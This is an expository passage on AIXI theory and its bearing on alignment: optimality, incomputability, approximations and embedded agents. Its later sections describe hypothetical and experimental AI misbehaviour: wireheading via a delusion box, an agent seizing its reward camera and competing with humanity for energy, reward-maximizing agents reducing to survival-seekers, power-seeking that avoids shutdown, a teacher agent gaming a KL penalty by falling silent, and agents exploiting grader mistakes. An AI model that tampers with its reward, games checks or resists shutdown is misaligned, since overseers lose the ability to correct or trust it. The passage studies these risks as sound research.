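If we add a third environment with a 1-bit program, its weight is 1/2. Its right lever gives a reward of 0.4, but its left lever gives none and permanently ends all reward. Starting with the left lever still has a value of 0.625, because the new environment adds nothing to that sum.

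If the agent starts with the right lever and receives 1, it is in the second environment and stays with that lever. If it receives 0.4, it could be in the first environment or the third, at odds of one to two. Pulling left would then earn 1/3 on average, while pulling right again earns a certain 0.4, so the agent pulls right again. The weighted sum for this plan is

$$\tfrac14 \times 0.8 + \tfrac18 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.8 = 0.85,$$

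and the agent starts with the right lever.

If the first environment is the real one, the agent will earn 0.4 at every step when it could have earned 1. A longer life would not help, since with $n$ steps left a switch is worth $n/3$ on average and staying is worth $0.4n$. More experience of the right lever would not help either. Both environments predict a payment of 0.4, so the odds remain one to two. By its own beliefs the agent is making the best choice, but those beliefs come entirely from the prior. (The trap only works because the agent has something to lose. If the right lever had paid nothing in these two environments, the agent would have tried the left one.)

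### What is proved about AIXI's optimality

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states more precisely that no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, although another agent may earn more in any particular one. This is nearly true by definition, because AIXI maximizes that average. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same average as a measure of intelligence in 2007, so AIXI automatically gets the top score.

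No agent, including AIXI, can learn to do well in every computable environment. Hutter gave the example of two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, pulling lever A first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and pulling lever B first leads to 0 forever. In the other, the levers are swapped. Whichever lever an agent pulls first, it does as badly as possible in one of the two environments.

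Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved something more damaging by generalizing the trap. Choose any policy $\pi$ that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$, then pays 0 forever. Now form a new prior,

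$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so $\nu$ keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the agent's belief. With rewards scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI with this prior will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as the expected value of $\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to avoid hell.

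An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure when the measure uses a different prior. It can also get stuck pulling any lever that gives some reward. When rewarded for predicting bits correctly, it can keep to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. So while a predictor is guaranteed to make only a limited number of extra mistakes when the programming language changes, an agent can lose almost all its reward.

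Nobody has managed to say what makes a machine "natural", though it may well be true that a machine with a one-bit program for hell is contrived and that a natural one would behave better. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on a reference machine leaves open which reference machine is natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a neutral standard by letting universal machines simulate each other at random, which failed because the process does not converge.

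They also showed that one of Hutter's earlier optimality results doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but among all computable environments every policy is, even one that always pulls the left lever. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like the original policy and 0 to one that acts like the rival, so the rival does worse there.

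AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, though not the value of actions it never takes. In MDPs where every mistake is recoverable, a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon keeps growing eventually becomes optimal.

Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that another method, Thompson sampling, approaches the optimal value in any computable environment. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. But this kind of guarantee compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current situation. An agent that has pulled the fatal lever meets this standard because every action is now equally good. Watkins and Dayan could require Q-learning to try every action in every state infinitely often because a finite MDP where this is possible contains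 no such lever.

### Why AIXI cannot be computed

The last sum in the AIXI formula covers the programs that produce a given sequence of percepts. Some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them (the halting problem). A computer can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight to a total when it produces the sequence. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

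*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine defines the prior. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could run it and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, then 1 forever after its first departure. The prior gives this environment some positive weight $w$. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its current behaviour. But its observations would always be consistent with this environment, so the expected value of departing would never fall below $w$. At some point AIXI would have to depart from what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

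Planning adds further difficulties. If two actions have exactly the same value, no amount of approximation will confirm the tie. An endless future also requires the calculation to take another limit. Leike and Hutter measured these difficulties with halting oracles, imaginary devices that report whether a program ever stops. A second-level oracle does this for programs that can consult a first-level oracle, and so on. The table gives the level sufficient for each version of AIXI.

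| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Endless future, Hutter's original definition | 3 | 2 |
| Endless future, recursive (Bellman) definition | 2 | 1 |

At level 1, an ordinary computer can still approach the answer by producing guesses that eventually settle down, though it can't detect when they have. Mathematicians call such an answer limit computable. Hutter's slides call AIXI limit computable, but Leike and Hutter proved this only for the two near-optimal versions at level 1. For some universal machines, even near-optimal versions of the original endless definition are not limit computable.

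The recursive definition is easier than the original one, which is expectimax taken to an infinite depth, because the two are not equivalent. The difference again comes from programs that stop producing output, which let the prior's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1 after any history. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, while the recursive one counts every reward received. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second action. So AIXI with an endless future maximizes expected reward only if we define it by the Bellman equation.

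### Death or ignorance

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, and proves that this is equivalent to moving to a state with zero reward forever. Adding a constant to all rewards, which normally wouldn't affect the agent's behaviour, can then change it. If every reward is negative, death becomes the best outcome. The longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of the danger on its present course gets to zero, whatever the true risk.

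Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the missing probability could equally well represent ignorance. Some programs in the mixture have stopped making predictions, but this isn't evidence about whether the world will end. The agent could then value a policy by its worst case over all the ways of assigning the missing probability to possible futures.

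The choice can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 at every step. A risky action pays 2, but each time it has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth

$$\sum_{t \ge 1} 2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = \tfrac23$$

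if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the worst possible future still pays 1 at every step, because this environment has no lower reward. The risky policy is then worth $1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43$, and the agent prefers it. If 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the two readings agree, and both give the value in the recursive Bellman equation. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory, and they do not claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst.

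Their framework also lets the agent maximize any continuous utility function of its history, so it no longer needs a reward signal. Without continuity, a goal may have no best policy. For example, if an agent can collect $1 - 1/t$ once, at whatever step $t$ it chooses, it always does better to wait one more step.

### AIXI with limits on time and length

Hutter also constructed a computable version called AIXI*tl*, which competes with every agent program of at most $l$ bits that uses at most $t$ units of time per step. Each competing program has to output an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. AIXI*tl* works as follows:

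1. Go through all possible mathematical proofs up to some fixed length, and keep each program for which there is a proof that it never overestimates its own value.
2. At each step, run all of these programs for time $t$.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.

AIXI*tl* acts on the highest estimate from any program within the limits that has such a proof. It will therefore choose a mediocre program with provably good estimates of its value over a program that acts far better but lacks them.

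The time per step is of order $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of only 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, the factor $2^l$ is roughly $10^{301}$. According to Hutter, the search for proofs takes even longer, because the proofs are usually much longer than the programs. Incomputability is therefore not the only obstacle to building AIXI, since AIXI*tl* is computable but no physical computer could run it. AIXI*tl* also has little to do with dynamic programming. Hutter doesn't use Bellman's equation even to define the value that a program must not overstate, which is the program's total future reward summed over the possible environments with the prior's weights.

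### Approximations and variants

The best-known attempt to build something like AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. They replaced the mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting, an efficient way to mix predictors that use only a limited amount of recent history. They replaced full expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Hutter's slides list seven test problems, including a maze, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man. The same agent learned all of them without being given the rules, using up to about a million steps of experience. This demonstrated generality, but only on very small problems. Within a few years, DQN was learning Atari games from the screen without using the Solomonoff prior.

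In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which keeps the mixture of environments but drops the planning tree. It uses a mixture of policies to predict its own future actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest value, assuming that it will then behave as predicted. This is the improvement step of policy iteration, so Self-AIXI is closer than AIXI to the methods that reinforcement learning took from Bellman. The original proof that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour needed strong assumptions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved near-optimality without those assumptions.

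Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, uses a mixture of predictors to estimate directly how much reward will follow each action over a fixed number of steps, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally takes a random one. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes as close as one likes to the best value still available, provided that the true pattern of rewards under its own behaviour is among the patterns it considers. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it never acts at random, and no deterministic policy can come within less than a quarter of the optimum in every environment.

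AIQI learns from the rewards observed after each action, much as BOXES did when learning to balance a pole, and doesn't bootstrap. An agent can therefore use a universal prior and be provably near-optimal without solving a Bellman equation.

AIXI's prior covers programs for its environment, and AIXI treats its own actions as free inputs from outside those programs. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the prior instead covers programs for whole universes that include the agent, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

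AIXI is incomputable, so no computable universe contains it, and a prior over computable universes would give zero weight to the universe the agent is in. Meulemans and colleagues therefore let the programs consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. With it, the agents and the universes that contain them belong to the same class, and several such agents can correctly predict each other.

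In this theory, an agent's own action is evidence about the world. Suppose two exact copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its action as a free input will defect, but one that predicts itself expects its copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. The Solomonoff prior favors this reasoning even when the agents are only similar, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents.

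## What has the theory of AIXI contributed to alignment so far?

The theory of AIXI has helped researchers state alignment problems more than it has helped solve them. Researchers have also used it to design safer agents with proven guarantees, but those agents can run only on very small problems. The work closest to practice is a 2024 study that partly tested one of the theory's predictions on a language model.

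### The delusion box

AIXI's reward is part of its input, so AIXI tries to bring about inputs with high reward, whatever is happening in the outside world. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would therefore find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau made a similar idea precise. They studied agents modelled on AIXI that have access to a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its inputs with any others.

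Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.7 per step, and the agent can spend one unrewarded step setting the box to show a reward of 1 from then on. Over 100 steps, working earns 70 and using the box earns 99, so an agent that has learned what the box does will use it.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. A goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached some goal, and the box can produce that observation. A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next input correctly, which is easy if the box always shows the same thing. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which wants to find out how its environment works, behaved entirely as expected, because it learns nothing from inputs it made up.

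They then let the environment read and change the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-maximizing agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Because the box gave the agent the highest reward at every step, its total reward depended only on how long its code stayed intact.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compared the delusion box with a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains. He noted that the comparison is exact only for agents that have a reward signal. An agent that instead valued states of the world, as described by its own model, would gain nothing by faking its inputs, but its designers would have to specify what they want in terms of that model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points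 out that an agent with a reward signal could inflate its reward without a delusion box, by altering the program that computes the reward or the human feedback that trains that program.

### Would an agent look for such a box?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover for itself that it can control its reward. In the paper's example, a magic box displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

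The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The camera hypothesis correctly predicts a reward of 1. No observation can refute this hypothesis, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera.

From then on the agent would want the camera to see a 1 forever. Cohen and Hutter explain in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation) that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

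The argument depends on six assumptions, and each of them might fail.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment. | It may not think about where reward comes from, if reward is not what it is trying to get. |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. | A very cautious agent would not try the experiment. |
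| It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. | To an agent that has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about computer memory. |
| The experiment is cheap. | For an agent that cares only about the next few minutes, it uses up a large share of the time that matters. |
| If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. | Designers might restrict the agent so that such an argument exists. |
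| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one if winning is possible. | Nobody may ever build an agent that advanced. |

Cohen accepts several of these exceptions. But he expects developers to want agents that plan far ahead in the real world and keep learning, and most of the exceptions don't cover such agents. The point about the two hypotheses is nearly a matter of logic. The prediction of catastrophe is much less certain, because it requires all six assumptions to hold for the same agent.

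*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes a design that exploits two of the exceptions. The design is meant to keep an agent from taking over the world to secure its reward. The agent spends each training episode sealed in a room with a human operator and maximizes only that episode's reward. Opening the room ends the episode, so the agent has nothing to gain from influencing the world outside.

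### Pessimistic agents

AIXI averages over all the environments it considers possible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst of the most probable ones. It ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until their total probability reaches $\beta$, say 95 per cent. It then scores each policy by its expected reward in whichever of those models is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest score. It lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward, or when every policy has a worst-case score of zero.

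Their main safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays 0 forever. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the weight of this model in the agent's prior, then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The guarantee covers the agent's whole life, though the mentor may still cause $E$. The designers don't have to define $E$ or even think of it. The guarantee requires the true environment to be among the agent's models and its rewards to stay above some positive minimum. Checking for $E$ must also be easy enough for $\mu_E$ to be among the models.

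Before $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the truth, so no evidence can count against it. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent takes seriously. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Leike and Hutter used almost the same construction to show that a bad prior can trap AIXI in a useless policy, while Cohen and Hutter use it to make an agent cautious.

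The agent has to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the shortest program for $\mu_E$ is 100 bits long, and the prior gives it a weight of $2^{-100}$. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, $1-\beta$ must be at most about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the evidence would raise the weight of the true model and of $\mu_E$ with it. The agent is also intractable unless its set of models is very simple. The proof applies equally to good events, so an agent this cautious would leave it to its mentor to find the first cure for a disease.

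Cohen and Hutter proved that, despite its pessimism, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent learns to favour the first.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same caution to an agent that has no reward and only imitates a demonstrator. The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. Suppose the demonstrator can only go left or right, and one model gives left a probability of 0.7 while another gives it 0.5. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.3, and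 asks for help with probability 0.2.

If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $w$ is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator consider more models. The asking must therefore die away, but the bound is very loose. With two actions, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, an imitator could ask at every one of its first 48 quadrillion steps without violating it.

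In a small simulation the imitator did far better than this. It took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million possible demonstrators. It asked for help with about 4 per cent of the requests, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy also starts from ideal agents like AIXI, but she wants computable agents with regret bounds. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy for its environment would get. No useful regret bound can hold in every environment, because some environments contain traps like the fatal lever. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that there are no traps.

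Cohen and Hutter describe a bound that Kosoy proved in 2019 for MDPs with traps. Her agent can consult an expert mentor and is given a finite set of environments that includes the true one. The mentor replaces dangerous exploration, much as it does for the pessimistic agent, but Kosoy's result is a regret bound, not only a statement about the limit. However, her class of environments is much smaller than AIXI's.

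The rest of the agenda is less complete. Choosing the best action by Bayesian reasoning is intractable when there are traps, even with a few deterministic MDPs with only a few states each. The true environment is also unlikely to be among the hypotheses of any agent we could actually run. To deal with this, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent plans for the worst of them. She has also proposed a way for an AI to infer and act on its user's values, but it remains a conjecture. She said in 2023 that most of the work was still to come.

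The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken up part of the programme. Its *Learning Theory* calls for guarantees that apply to agents running on the largest computers, rather than to "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". It asks for a prior that favours simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, but under which the best plan and the regret can both be computed in a reasonable time. AISI lists this among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

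### A prediction tested on a language model

Developers usually penalize a language model for drifting away from a reference model. If the reference model imitates people, they hope the penalty will stop the language model from doing anything too inhuman. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty can fail to do this, using algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind the Solomonoff prior.

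The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $b$ it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)},$$

where $a$ runs over possible sequences of actions. If people never do something, and $b$ copies them perfectly, then $b$ gives it probability zero and any policy that does it has an infinite divergence. But an imitator that has seen limited data can't be sure that people never do it. If the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the trained policy can do it one time in a thousand at no cost, and more often at a moderate cost.

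Cohen and colleagues proved that a policy's divergence from the imitator can be small even if the policy earns nearly the maximum reward. Suppose the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor with the Solomonoff prior, and something happens for the first time. For every program that predicts how people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until this event and predicts reward-maximizing actions afterwards. Both programs have predicted the past equally well, so if the second is $\Delta$ bits longer, the imitator gives it $2^{-\Delta}$ times as much weight. A policy that switches to maximizing reward after the event therefore has a divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits over its whole life.

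$\Delta$ is roughly the length of a program that recognizes the event and defines the reward, plus a number the program needs in its search for a good policy. $\Delta$ does not depend on how well the people behaved. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

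To test the idea, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference model. After each of the student's replies, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The agent's KL budget for a whole conversation of 256 tokens was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10 nats, the agent could commit to a pattern to which Mixtral assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

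With the larger budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral assigned more silence a high probability, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it fell silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original Mixtral better than the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

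Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence had at least as large a share of empty replies, although their average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average. This advice follows directly from the proof, in which the agent's switch adds to the divergence only once.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the proof, the new behaviour is simple because "maximize reward" is a short instruction, but silence is simple for a different reason, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor. Language models tend to continue any repeated pattern, which could explain why Mixtral came to assign silence a high probability, without invoking the Solomonoff prior. The researchers guessed, without seeing Mixtral's training data, that silent teachers are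 rarer than 1 in 22,000 among real people. They discarded one of their four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn enough reward, so the results describe only agents that optimized successfully.

The basic phenomenon was also already known. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as training on an imperfect reward moves a model away from its reference model, its performance on the real goal first rises and then falls. The theory of AIXI added an explanation of why bad policies are so close to the reference model, and a reason to expect that better imitators would not solve the problem.

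Cohen and colleagues also suggested using the pessimistic imitator from 2021 as the reference. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real demonstrator does, as long as the true model is among those it considers plausible. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. But the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help, and in 2024 they knew of no practical way to build such an imitator for language. They thought using several models to approximate the full set of plausible ones might be a step in the right direction, but were reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

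### An agent outside its world

In AIXI's formula, actions enter the environment from outside, and nothing in the environment can alter how AIXI chooses them. Ring and Orseau open their paper by calling this a strong and unrealistic assumption. A real agent runs on a computer that other things can damage, copy or reprogram. AIXI could learn to predict that its rewards will stop if a heavy weight falls on its computer, but it would still plan as if it would go on choosing the best actions afterwards. Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of its world.

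Several papers each repair one part of this picture. Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave AIXI a way to represent its own death. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) let the environment change the agent's memories, which AIXI assumes are perfect. They showed that in some environments an agent whose memory can be changed this way can be optimal only if it acts at random. Meulemans and colleagues go furthest, because their universal agent includes itself in its hypotheses, but it depends on an imaginary oracle.

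Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on the difference between death and ignorance, thinks that AIXI should be the central model for agent foundations. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of essays, he argues that researchers should state its supposed limitations rigorously within the theory. He expects that many can be repaired there or do not arise in practice. The papers above give him some support, because each turned a vague complaint into a theorem or a definition, but they have not yet led to one agent that has all the repairs and could run on a real computer.

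### AIXI Labs and its critics

In 2026 Wyeth helped start AIXI Labs, a safety organization that treats language models as the best known approximations of AIXI. It wants to use the theory to understand these models, and opposes training them to be more like AIXI. It expects agents that learn continually from reward over long periods to converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though it says it still has to make this claim rigorous. It also plans to adapt Cohen's cautious agents to language models. Wyeth himself provisionally makes the weaker claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

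The comparison between AIXI and language models is more convincing for prediction than for planning. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text, a task that Solomonoff's predictor performs ideally, and Ilya Sutskever has argued that neural networks generalize because they roughly favour short programs. But AIXI's exhaustive search through possible futures has no close counterpart in PPO or GRPO.

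Critics object that AIXI solves the wrong problem. Developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, and they would stop using it if their systems ignored what it was meant to convey. AIXI is defined to pursue the reward itself, so an agent that approaches AIXI has no reason to respect the developers' intention. Current developers mostly combine pretraining with short episodes of reinforcement learning, whose results they can judge fairly easily. On this view, this combination's success pushes developers to keep building systems that respond to reward as a signal, and a theory that leaves out this pressure is of little use for predicting what they will build.

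Other sceptics accept the mathematics but think that automating alignment research is a better use of effort. Some worry that a working theory of AIXI could make AI more capable before it makes AI safer. AIXI Labs replies that engineers usually build new capabilities before theorists explain them, as with the 1983 pole-balancing system.

One critic has suggested how AIXI's defenders could connect the theory to real systems. They could describe a series of agents, beginning with ones like today's, in which each is better than the last at working out what people want. They would then have to show that a later agent starts to ignore people's signals, as AIXI would. The 2024 experiment does not do this, because its teacher was pursuing a crude score from the beginning.

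## Did the picture of a reward-maximizing agent mislead alignment researchers?

AIXI pursues reward by definition, whereas a language model's goals depend on its training. Many alignment researchers assumed that language models would resemble AIXI in this respect. They reasoned that an optimal policy in an MDP maximizes reward, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning will have reward as its goal once it is good enough.

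This inference conflates three claims. The first is that reward defines the optimum, because once someone has fixed a reward function, the Bellman equation determines which policies are best. The second is that reward shapes the updates, because methods like REINFORCE use it to set how much to change the probability of each action. These two claims are mathematical. The third, that the trained policy represents reward and acts to get it, is empirical.

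The factory example shows how much these claims can differ. A note on the wall that reads "if the machine is worn, repair it" is an optimal policy because no other policy would earn more, even though the note contains nothing about money.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target. He had a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning and admitted that he, too, had mistakenly thought it was.

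He was mainly discussing policy gradient methods, in which the reward scales an update that strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led the robot to do this are about rubbish and bins, so these grow stronger. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its training has never strengthened button-pressing, and it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that neglects rubbish.

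Turner argued that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. The standard example is an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

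A policy with two weights is enough to produce the effect. Let the log-odds of moving right be

$$z = w_1 c + 2w_2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The constant 2 stands for a conspicuous cue that is always present, such as the direction in which the level continues. In training $c$ is always 1, so every update that favours moving right raises $w_2$ by twice as much as $w_1$. If both weights start at zero and $w_1$ reaches 1, then $z$ is 5 and the agent moves right 99 per cent of the time. Now put the coin on the left. The log-odds fall only to 3, and the agent still moves right 95 per cent of the time, although every reward it ever received was for the coin.

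Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also found that salient features drive much of agents' later behavior. They trained agents on one task after another in more than 100 different sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. But these small agents have no concept of reward, so their failure to pursue it is weak evidence about a system whose training data includes thousands of pages on how developers train AI.

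Turner also objected to arguments from convergence theorems such as Watkins and Dayan's, which requires an agent to try every action in every state. A robot that did this would soon destroy itself, and a sensible agent can decline to try some actions, much as a person can avoid an addictive drug. The theorem then doesn't establish how the agent's policy would value those actions.

### The power-seeking theorem

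Turner had himself proved one of the best-known results about ideal agents. In 2021 he and four co-authors showed that in many MDPs, optimal policies tend to keep more options available. They called this power-seeking, and defined power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose an agent can go left to a state A, where it must stay, or right to a fork, where it can go to either B or C and stay there. If the agent is patient enough, only the reward in its final state matters. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to A, B and C. In four of them the largest reward is at B or C, so the optimal policy starts by going right. If A means being switched off and going right leads to 99 possible final states instead of two, then staying switched on is optimal for 99 per cent of the assignments.

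The general theorem requires a symmetry of this kind. If the futures that one action leaves open include a copy of the futures that a second action leaves open, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

The theorem does not prove that advanced AI will resist being switched off, though it's easy to see why people cited it as proof. It counts reward functions, and developers do not pick theirs at random. If a developer rewards the agent only for being in A, the optimal policy goes straight to A. The theorem also covers only optimal policies. The CoinRun agent was close to optimal on its training levels, but its performance there did not predict where it would run when the coin moved.

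Turner later came to doubt that we can learn much about trained policies from results about optimal ones. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli had replaced optimality with a weaker condition, that changing some parameter can redirect the agent's choices towards many different outcomes. That is an improvement, but someone still has to show that training produces such agents and doesn't steer them towards the harmless outcomes.

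### Why training might favour reward-seeking anyway

Turner's critics agreed that a policy need not want reward, but some expected training to favour policies that do. An agent that understands its situation could follow the rule "do whatever I expect to earn reward", which works on every task, including those where the grader makes mistakes. If a grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer on one task in fifty, an agent that wants the grader's approval will earn a little more reward than one that wants to solve the tasks, and training updates will favour it.

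People are the usual counterexample to the picture of a reward-maximizing agent, since most of them don't devote their lives to stimulating their brain's reward centres. The critics doubted that this was strong evidence, because human brains may not be pure reinforcement learners.

Whether reinforcement learning produces an agent that seeks reward depends a lot on what the policy contains beforehand. In 2022 Turner asked why an early agent would have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, any more than thoughts about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked pretraining. A language model already has the concepts of a grader and a test suite before its first reinforcement learning update, and later updates can build on them.

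Planning is the other complication. Turner accepted that AIXI would pursue reward, and suspected that whether other agents would depends on how much of their computation goes into looking ahead. A planner that predicts the reward in each possible future and picks the future with the highest reward does use reward to decide. But it first has to learn to predict reward, and a predictor trained on CoinRun could associate reward with the right-hand end just as easily as the policy did.

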